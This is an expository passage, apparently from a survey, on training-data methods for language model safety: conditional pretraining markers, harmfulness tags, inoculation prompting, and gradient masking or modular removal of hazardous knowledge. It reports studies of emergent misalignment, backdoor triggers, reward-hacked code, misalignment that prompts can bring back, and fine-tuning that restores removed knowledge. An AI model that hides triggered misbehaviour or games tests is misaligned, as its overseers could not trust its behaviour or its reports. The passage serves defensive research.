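In these methods, a developer or a server calculates the weights. Language models may also learn on their own to rely more on text from some sources than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two invented sources whose reliability the model could learn only from the training data.

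The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on questions about 4,000 famous people. In most of the questions, a made-up alias such as "xyz" replaced the person's name. Separate training examples linked aliases to people, for instance by stating that xyz is Cleopatra. Each of these definitions began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as source names.

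In the first stage of training, definitions from the reliable source always matched the answers to the training questions, while definitions from the unreliable source never did. For example, if the reliable source defined the alias xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases from both sources, with no questions. The researchers then asked questions about these new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition.

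The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition came from the reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences across 20 repeats of the experiment as "small but significant". The difference was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage changed how the model learned in the second.

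The model learned to predict the definitions from both sources about equally well, with practically the same loss, but it made less use of the unreliable source's definitions when it answered questions. It still learned something from them, since false definitions in the first stage slightly reduced accuracy compared with having no definition.

Further experiments varied how well a source's name predicted whether its definitions were true. When the name had no predictive value, the model treated both sources alike. When the name predicted this correctly 95 per cent of the time, the model used the reliable source's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions.

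The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, and it appeared reliably only when the person's name came last in the definition. For reasons that remain unexplained, when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a completely new source than with those from the reliable one. This did not happen when they combined the two stages.

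### Possible explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three explanations. The model may have learned that one string means "is" and the other "is not". This fits the results, but doesn't explain why the model would apply the distinction to new aliases when nothing in the second stage rewarded it.

Alternatively, the model may store all the definitions but learn to look up only those from the reliable source when it answers a question. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which source had defined the alias in a question. The classifier failed with the standard word order, even though the effect was present. Krasheninnikov concludes in a July 2024 summary that this explanation is wrong or incomplete as stated.

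The third explanation concerns gradients. After the first stage, the gradients from reliable definitions were closer in direction to the gradients from questions about the same person than those from unreliable definitions were. Training on a reliable definition would therefore improve the answers more. The effect weakened when each update used a larger batch of examples, as a theory about this kind of alignment predicts. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything in the experiment, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

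### What other experiments found

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar experiment with GPT-3. Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions, each of which agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the other 20 chatbots.

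| How often the unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often GPT-3 gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

This effect is much stronger than the one Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, but the tests differ. GPT-3 had to choose between two conflicting descriptions, and only had to repeat the one it chose. The researchers also asked GPT-3 to act on the more reliable description, but the results were inconclusive.

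Models also enter fine-tuning with preferences from pretraining. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. When one version read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the facts in the newspaper-style version a higher probability 63.9 per cent of the time. It also preferred the facts in text with good spelling over those in text with poor spelling 59.5 per cent of the time. A formal style may therefore help a false claim twice, because quality classifiers also tend to score such text higher.

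Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that models favour kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added biographies written in a neutral style. When nine out of ten of these supported the novels, the model came to prefer the novels' facts, even for people the added biographies didn't mention. This resembles how the Dawid–Skene method gives more weight to annotators who agree with the majority, and it creates a similar risk. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make an unreliable source look consistent.

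Other work suggests that source names have less influence in more realistic text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that fine-tuned models on thousands of machine-written documents supporting a false fact. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none made little difference to how firmly the model adopted the false fact. Agreement among the documents and clear statements of the claim mattered more. But all the documents supported the same claim, so the experiments didn't test which sources a model would favor when sources in the new data conflict.

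*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examined how models handle conflicting sources in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters. Models favored information from reputable sources, but this preference could reverse when a less credible source's information was repeated. Instructions in the prompt did not fully fix this. Combining such instructions with fine-tuning made models ignore repetition while keeping their original source preferences.

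Consistent errors are a problem even when the training data doesn't name any sources. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would divide its probability equally between correct and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0 per cent of the probability, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solutions got only 48.8 per cent. In another test with a different false rule, they got 55.6 per cent, so consistency alone doesn't determine whether a model will learn an error as readily as the truth.

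## Marking bad data instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep bad text in the training data at full weight and add a label marking it as bad. The model still learns the text, but the aim is for it to connect such text with the label and so not produce anything similar in ordinary use.

### Why a developer might keep harmful text

A model that never trains on harmful text may be worse at recognising it, as Longpre and colleagues found with toxicity. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem with harmful requests. They used classifiers to score web text for harm from 0 to 5, then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They gave each model ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. These problems are harmless, but fine-tuning on them can weaken safety training.

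The team measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. It was 38.8 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered text and 43.8 per cent for the model trained only on text with a score of 0. Maini and colleagues think the second model never learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had not seen any. But the strict filter also removed mildly sensitive text, so the model may simply have known less about the subjects of the requests. (Other researchers have found that toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to control later.)

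### Conditional pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labels in pretraining with a method called conditional training. A program splits each document into sentences and scores each one, for example with a toxicity classifier. It puts a "good" marker before sentences that pass a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns to predict the markers and the sentences together:

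loss = −ln P(marker 1, sentence 1, marker 2, sentence 2, ...)

When someone uses the model, the software starts the text with the good marker. The model then continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training.

Suppose 10 per cent of the training sentences have the bad marker. A particular insult appears in 1 in 100 of these, and in 1 in 10,000 of the sentences marked good, because the classifier missed a few. A model without markers that copied these frequencies would produce the insult at a rate of

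0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109

or about once in 920 sentences. With the good marker, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000. With the bad marker, it rises to 1 in 100, so anyone who can insert that marker gets a more abusive model than ordinary training would have produced. The classifier's misses also still matter, since they teach the model that the insult can follow the good marker.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored 4,096 texts from each model for toxicity. The average score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with markers.

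The researchers also compared markers with filtering and weighting, using toxicity, personal information and badly formatted Python code as the unwanted content. Filtering was usually the second-best method at reducing unwanted content, and the best for code formatting. But for code and personal information, it made the model's predictions differ most from GPT-3's, and the researchers used that difference as a rough measure of lost general ability. Weighting sentences by their scores reduced unwanted content only slightly and still lowered general ability considerably. Markers had the best overall balance between reducing unwanted content and preserving ability, although filtering did better on a test of writing working programs.

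Markers worked better when they were introduced earlier in training. On personal information, the model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when the markers first appeared halfway through training and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth.

None of this made the models safe against deliberate attacks. The researchers had another language model write prompts meant to make the models produce unwanted text, building on the most successful prompts in each round. After ten rounds, the attacks were still getting more effective against every model, including those trained with markers.

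### Harmfulness tags

Maini and colleagues used a similar idea in a larger model. They inserted a "potentially unsafe" tag at random positions throughout harmful passages, rather than one marker before each sentence. The number of tags is about 5 per cent of the passage's length, so a passage of 400 tokens gets about 20. Safe text never gets a tag. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag can serve as a warning that the text is becoming harmful.

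A method called Safe Beam Search uses this warning when the model writes. Ordinary beam search holds several unfinished answers, extends each with likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. After extending the answers, Safe Beam Search checks how likely the tag is to come next in each one. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then keeps the most probable answers from the rest.

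Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chances that the tag follows them are 4, 0.1, 3 and 0.2 per cent. The software drops the first and third candidates, even though the first was the most probable. Because the method always discards half, it drops two good candidates when all four are harmless and keeps two harmful ones when all four are harmful.

Besides adding tags, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite milder harmful text with added context. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. For the most harmful text, they generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and articles explaining why the harmful behaviour is wrong.

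| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of milder harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags as well | 8.4% |

The rewritten and added text produced more than half of the improvement over unfiltered text, before any tags were added. Rewriting also puts the warning in the passage, so the warning doesn't depend on a special token or on a search method like Safe Beam Search, which someone who downloads an open-weight model can choose not to use.

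When the team used tags only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, attacks succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent when it used tags in pretraining. The benefit of early tags is probably smaller than this difference, because the 8 per cent figure appears to come from the model that was also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral education.

### When in pretraining to start

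*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same set of methods with different starting points. The models also had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One model used the methods from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, and one trained only on safe text throughout.

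The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. With Safe Beam Search, starting from the beginning worked best at both stages, perhaps because the model had longer to learn which text the tag goes with.

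Automated attacks that search for a string of characters to add to a harmful request were an exception. Safe Beam Search worked much better against them in models that had started at 20 or 60 per cent. With ordinary sampling, timing made little difference to how well these attacks worked.

Starting early did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2 per cent when the methods began at the start, and 36.1 per cent with only safe text. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the scores were 12.7 and 6.0 per cent. This larger gap fits the concern that a strict filter removes useful facts, though the rewritten text may also have been easier to learn from. The models that started earlier also saw more of the added safety text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, although Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text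 did not consistently make a model safer.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer fine-tunes the model on this data, then removes the instruction when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the examples asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalisation.

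This may work because the instruction makes the training update for the Spanish words smaller. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the push on that word (1 minus its probability) falls from 0.99 to 0.05, much as if the developer had given the Spanish a small example weight. The capital letters are still unexpected, so the model still learns them. In a similar explanation, Tan and colleagues say that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

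The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility towards people. When the training examples described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant", this wider misbehaviour became much rarer, but the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that described the coding errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

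An instruction can protect against a backdoor, a planted trigger that switches on bad behaviour, even when the developer doesn't know what the trigger is. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. An instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when an unusual token appeared was enough to protect the model. Calling the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective. The team also found early signs that inoculation can block subliminal learning, in which a trait passes to a model through seemingly unrelated data.

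Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting* (a separate paper with the same main title), tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data:

- programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating
- mathematics conversations that taught a model to agree with the user
- persuasive but abusive Reddit replies

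In each case, suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour while mostly preserving the useful skill. With two of the four instructions tested on the programs, one model wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training example showed cheating.

Small changes in wording could make a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced excessive agreement much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction that strongly produces the bad behaviour in the model before training. In four of the five cases they tested, instructions that produced the behaviour more strongly tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the instructions produced the behaviour and the test could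 not show which would work best.

The method requires a developer to know what the bad behaviour is. Early experiments suggested that it may work less well with longer training. Two of the six models tested also became more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

### How inoculation changes the gradient

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on strongly "evil" answers, then had another language model rate its new answers for evil from 0 to 100. The average rating was 91.7 without protection and 31.6 when each training example began with one of three inoculation prompts.

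This protection also interfered with harmless learning. After training on evil answers written in capitals, an unprotected model used capitals for 99.4 per cent of its text, and the inoculated model for 54.8 per cent. A single fixed prompt almost completely prevented the model from learning the evil trait but also stopped it from learning to use capitals, so a developer may have to accept some of the bad trait to teach the good one.

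The prompts lowered the average loss on the evil training text from 3.703 to 3.358, as the surprise explanation predicts, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.831. The team also measured how closely the gradient's push on the model's internal activity matched a direction associated with evil answers. On a scale where 1 means the push is entirely in that direction, the value fell from 0.0122 to 0.0023.

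However, this change in direction doesn't explain the protection. When Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient without inoculation, the model still became evil, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0 after one pass through the data. Removing it during inoculation also made little difference, with scores of 1.1 and 1.2. The reduced loss fits the results better, but the researchers say there is still no complete explanation.

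Inoculation is also poor at removing a trait a model already has. In a model that was already strongly evil, the three prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points compared with unprotected training on the same data. Preventative steering, a related method that adds the evil direction to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards, lowered the score by 61 points. Single prompts did somewhat better than the set of three, though still much worse than steering.

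### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

An inoculated model may have learned the bad behaviour and linked it to the training instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*, using a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of these models gave that name in at most 1 per cent of answers. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100 per cent in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

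Other prompts also brought the behaviour back, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. The results varied widely between training runs. The harmless instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others give the Hitler answer up to 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers used a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to that instruction brought the behaviour back.

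Inoculation works better when the model generates its own training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the test prompt included that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, prompts that were similar to the instruction or opposite in meaning no longer caused any misalignment.

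Models can also learn such a condition when nobody has added a label. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training recipes were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and had no fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. Ordinary safety tests can easily miss this behaviour.

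*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal activity similar to what the inoculation instruction produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version that uses an invented "quarantine" token in the instructions. Telling the model it was *not* in quarantine often still brought back the bad behaviour, so the model had learned to respond more to the token than to the meaning of the sentence.

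### Warnings that a claim is false

*Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that labelling a claim as false largely fails to stop a model from believing it after fine-tuning, although a person who reads that a story is untrue usually doesn't believe it. After models trained on documents that said a claim was false, their average belief in such claims rose from 2.5 to 88.6 per cent. Without the warnings, it rose to 92.4 per cent. The warnings therefore reduced the increase by only 3.8 points, or about 4 per cent.

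The update rule suggests one reason why marking a claim as false may not stop a model from learning it. Suppose the training data includes the sentence "It is false that the Amble flooded in 1962", about an invented river. If the model gives "1962" a probability of 0.001, the push on that word is 0.999, whether or not the sentence begins with "It is false that". Training strengthens the connection between the river and the year because this helps to predict the document. A model that learned "the Amble flooded in 1962" could predict the sentence as well as one that learned "the claim about 1962 is false", so the loss does not favor the second.

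An inoculation prompt is different because it describes something the model can already do, such as speak Spanish. The model can then predict much of the training text without changing. A warning that a claim is false doesn't specify what the claim will be, so the model still has to learn it.

Conditional pretraining works because the training data contains many examples of both good and bad text, and the marker helps the model predict which kind comes next. It doesn't depend on making the bad text predictable in advance. When someone uses the model, the software supplies the marker for good text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment on trust in sources had a similar contrast, since the training questions matched one source's definitions and contradicted the other's. Documents that all repeat and deny the same claim don't provide this contrast.

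If this explanation is right, a developer who labels false claims should also train the model on questions whose correct answers depend on the label. That might teach the model to use the label when answering, as well as to reproduce it with the claim. Labeling would still be a poor way to handle weapons instructions, because the model would learn the instructions along with the label, and a user could try to extract them through prompting or further training.

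## Confining what is learned to removable parts of the network

A model that trains on labelled weapons instructions still stores them somewhere in its parameters. If developers could control where, they could remove the instructions by deleting that part of the network before releasing the model. Several methods attempt this by limiting which parameters certain examples can change.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) described the general technique. An ordinary example weight applies to the whole network, whereas gradient routing gives each example a separate weight for each part of the network, usually 1 for the parts the example may change and 0 for the rest. The weights affect only the gradients, so the whole network still helps to predict the text.

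In one experiment, the team trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to one of the many numbers that pass from layer to layer. After training, the words most closely linked to this number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the team had confined only "California". If this effect, which they call absorption, also occurs with dangerous subjects, a developer would not have to label every harmful document.

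Cloud and colleagues also trained a small model on children's stories and confined what it learned from stories about trees and forests to some extra neurons, which they then deleted. When they labelled only some of these stories, this method removed the subject better than filtering out the labelled stories did.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Before training starts, this method divides the parameters into a part to keep and a part to remove. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and units that process each token further. In the main experiments, the removable part of each layer was one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 or 4,096 units.

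The update depends on the label a classifier gave the example. K stands for the parameters to keep and R for the removable ones.

| Example | How the network processes it | New K | New R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | Normally | K | R − step size × gradient |
| Labelled as retain domain | With R set to 0 | K − step size × gradient | R |
| Unlabelled | Normally | K − step size × gradient | R − step size × gradient |

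After training, the developer permanently sets R to 0. The retain-domain examples prepare the network for this. If K always trained with R switched on, it could come to depend on R, and deleting R would damage the model's other abilities. Only a minority of the harmless text needs to be used this way, so the classifier can leave anything doubtful unlabelled.

### Where to block the gradient

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates to produce its output. Shilov and colleagues instead calculated every gradient normally, then set the gradients for K to 0 just before the update.

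A network with two parameters shows the difference. It multiplies an input of 1 by the first parameter, 2, to get an activation of 2. It then multiplies this by the second parameter, 3, to get an output of 6. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at the output is 1. Working backwards gives:

gradient for second parameter = 1 × activation = 2

gradient for activation = 1 × second parameter = 3

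gradient for first parameter = 3 × input = 3

Suppose the example is harmful and the developer wants to keep both parameters unchanged. Blocking the gradient at the activation keeps the first parameter unchanged, but the second still has a gradient of 2. With a step size of 0.1, it moves from 3 to 2.8, so the kept part has learned from the harmful example. Setting both parameter gradients to 0 prevents this.

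Blocking the gradient at an activation also blocks it from everything earlier on that path. If a removable parameter produced the input, it gets no gradient through this path and learns less from an example it is supposed to learn from. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, the model with blocked activations finished training about as good at prediction as a filtered model was after 20 per cent of its training. The older method also left some layers unmasked, which let more of the unwanted subject into the part of the network that was kept.

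### Removing Spanish with incomplete labels

Shilov and colleagues first tested their method on a model with 64 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the forget domain. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to see what happens when a classifier misses part of the harmful text.

With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained on no Spanish. It was also somewhat worse at English, performing about as well as a filtered model that had completed 80 per cent of its training. When the team varied the classifier's errors more widely, masking removed more Spanish than filtering at almost every setting where the classifier missed some of the Spanish. The advantage was especially large when the classifier found between 40 and 80 per cent of it.

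The team also measured "leakage", which compares the model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. With filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

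Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but covers a narrow range of sizes. The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign unreasonably low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the model still has some of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons but not when they measured leakage.

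### Why unlabelled examples may go to the removable part

The masking rule doesn't stop unlabelled Spanish from changing the kept parameters, so something else must explain the low leakage. Once labelled Spanish has trained the removable part, that part responds strongly to Spanish text. A parameter's gradient depends on the activation it receives, as in the small network above, so unlabelled Spanish should produce larger gradients in the removable part. That part also improves the model's predictions of Spanish text, which leaves less error for the kept part to correct, much as an inoculation prompt does.

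Shilov and colleagues checked whether this happens by switching off the masks in a trained model and measuring the gradients for new stories, relative to the size of the parameters. These relative gradients were mostly larger in the removable part for Spanish stories and in the kept part for English stories.

The evidence is incomplete, however. The kept part received gradients of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger for English, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate because so many of its words never appear in English, whereas sentences about growing a dangerous virus share most of their vocabulary with ordinary biology.

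### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They took the labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which labels whole articles, so an article about a disease could contain plenty of biology without being labelled as biology.

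They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects, and a negative figure means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

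| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved related subjects better than the strict filter. But the masked model lost some general knowledge, while both filtered models gained some because they spent the same training time on fewer subjects. These results measure only how well the models predicted text. The models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities to give useful results.

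The team then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 50 steps for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, 325 for the weak filter, and 350 each for the strict filter and for masking. Those 350 steps contained 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds of the number in the whole training set.

Part of this resistance could reflect a weaker model. The team therefore compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all were equally good at general text. The masked model then resisted for about as long as the one trained with the weak filter. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, so the deletion probably removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

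### Separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. For each subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer, alongside a large core that is always active. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module process it together, and the module always learns from it. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off.

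Unlike selective gradient masking, GRAM lets some labelled text change the core. In the main experiments, each virology batch had a 0.5 probability of also updating the core. To test the effect of this probability, the researchers used children's stories, with four story topics as the removable subjects. In the table, a score of 1 means that the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model does at the end of training, and 0.7 means that it predicts the text as well as the ordinary model does after 70 per cent of training.

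| | Topic never updates the core | Topic always updates the core |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topic with its module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topic with its module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Topic with its module off, after fine-tuning on it | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn about the topics makes the model better at everything, including the topics it is supposed to lose. The scores with modules off are high partly because children's stories are so similar. In the main comparison on these stories, models trained without any data on a topic still scored 0.78 on it, and GRAM scored 0.77.

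For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had a module and about 40 million tokens of text. GRAM roughly matched filtering in both what it removed and what it kept. It also resisted fine-tuning much better than an unlearning method applied to the finished model, although the fine-tuning test used only about half a million tokens per subject.

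A simpler method worked about as well. The team trained a model on data without the four subjects, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. The labelled virology text could not change the frozen model at all, so this method was stricter than GRAM.

GRAM's advantage appeared when half the data had no labels. Filtering and the add-on method both had to treat the unlabelled text as general, and their models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to lose. GRAM trained the core and all the modules on that text and scored 0.60 on those subjects, with slightly worse general performance (0.96 against 0.99 for filtering). This supports the claim that modules absorb unlabelled text on their subject, but Roland and colleagues had to change the sizes of the core and modules to get good results, and they have not tested that claim directly.

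The team also trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects while staying close on the rest. GRAM followed the same pattern. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects.

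The evidence is weakest for the largest models. The team trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, probably because the team had changed how the software combined gradients without adjusting another setting to match.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

These methods have to be in place when the model first learns the subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move hazardous knowledge within models that had already been trained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Two of the three models they tested have 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

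REX adds eight new experts to each layer. They start as copies of the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and REX weakens the experts it copied. In later training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text changes only the original experts, while the new ones are switched off. Both kinds of text also train the router, and additional losses train it to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer can then delete those experts.

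Deleting the new experts removed only some of the relevant knowledge. Intern-S2, one of the models, scored 79.4 per cent on the WMDP-Bio questions with them and 64.3 per cent without them, losing only 28 per cent of its advantage over random guessing. Deleting the same number of original experts at random left the score at 78.9 per cent, which shows that the new experts did hold relevant knowledge. The rest of the network held some too, so Jin and colleagues applied RMU to the remaining parameters, which brought the score down to 29.6 per cent.

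On Qwen3.5, another of the models, putting the new experts back after this clean-up raised the score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. The experts therefore contain enough to restore the ability, but the other parameters may also have contained the knowledge before the clean-up.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores in per cent.

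| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 with RMU alone | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5 with REX | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 with RMU alone | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Intern-S2 with REX | 29.6 | 55.0 |

REX held up much better, though Intern-S2 still regained a lot of hazardous knowledge. The team reattached the new experts for the fine-tuning, so that the experts could absorb such knowledge, then deleted them again. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the scores are weak evidence of what that person could recover.

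### Several models from one training run

A developer who wants a filtered model for the public and a complete one for approved scientists would normally have to train two models. With a removable part, one training run can produce both. GRAM's four modules allow 16 combinations, and the model's score on a subject stayed about the same when the other modules were on too. But the add-ons in the simpler method interfered with one another when combined.

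Even before the deletion, however, the model may be worse than an ordinary one. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strictest form of masking left so little room for biology that the complete model was only as good at it as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the computing power. Shilov and colleagues raised this figure to 70 per cent by enlarging the removable part and letting biology text change some shared parameters. After the deletion, the figure fell to 12 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a model trained on filtered data.

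The developer also has to protect the complete model, since anyone who steals it gets the dangerous part too. The developer must usually choose which subjects to make removable before training. To avoid this, *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) proposes sorting the training data into groups by meaning, without labels, and assigning the groups to separate blocks of parameters so that later removal does less damage.

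### What a mask guarantees

A mask with a weight of 0 guarantees that a correctly labeled example's gradient adds nothing to the kept parameters, whatever the example contains and however often the model trains on it. A small example weight doesn't guarantee this, because repeating the example many times can offset the low weight.

The guarantee depends on the labels, which come from the same kind of classifier that a filter uses. In the earlier example, a filter with 95 per cent recall left 2,500 harmful documents in the training data. If leakage were 1 per cent, masking would reduce their effect to that of 25 documents. But the 1 per cent figure comes from observations of a small model learning Spanish, and the update rule does not ensure it. When the classifier wrongly labels a harmless document as harmful, the public model loses what it could have learned from that document, as it would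 with a filter.

Even correctly labelled examples can influence the kept part indirectly. They change the removable part, which then helps to process unlabelled text and so affects the gradients that update the kept part. Some designs also share parameters between the two parts. In the Spanish experiment, text in both languages updated the numbers that represent each token.

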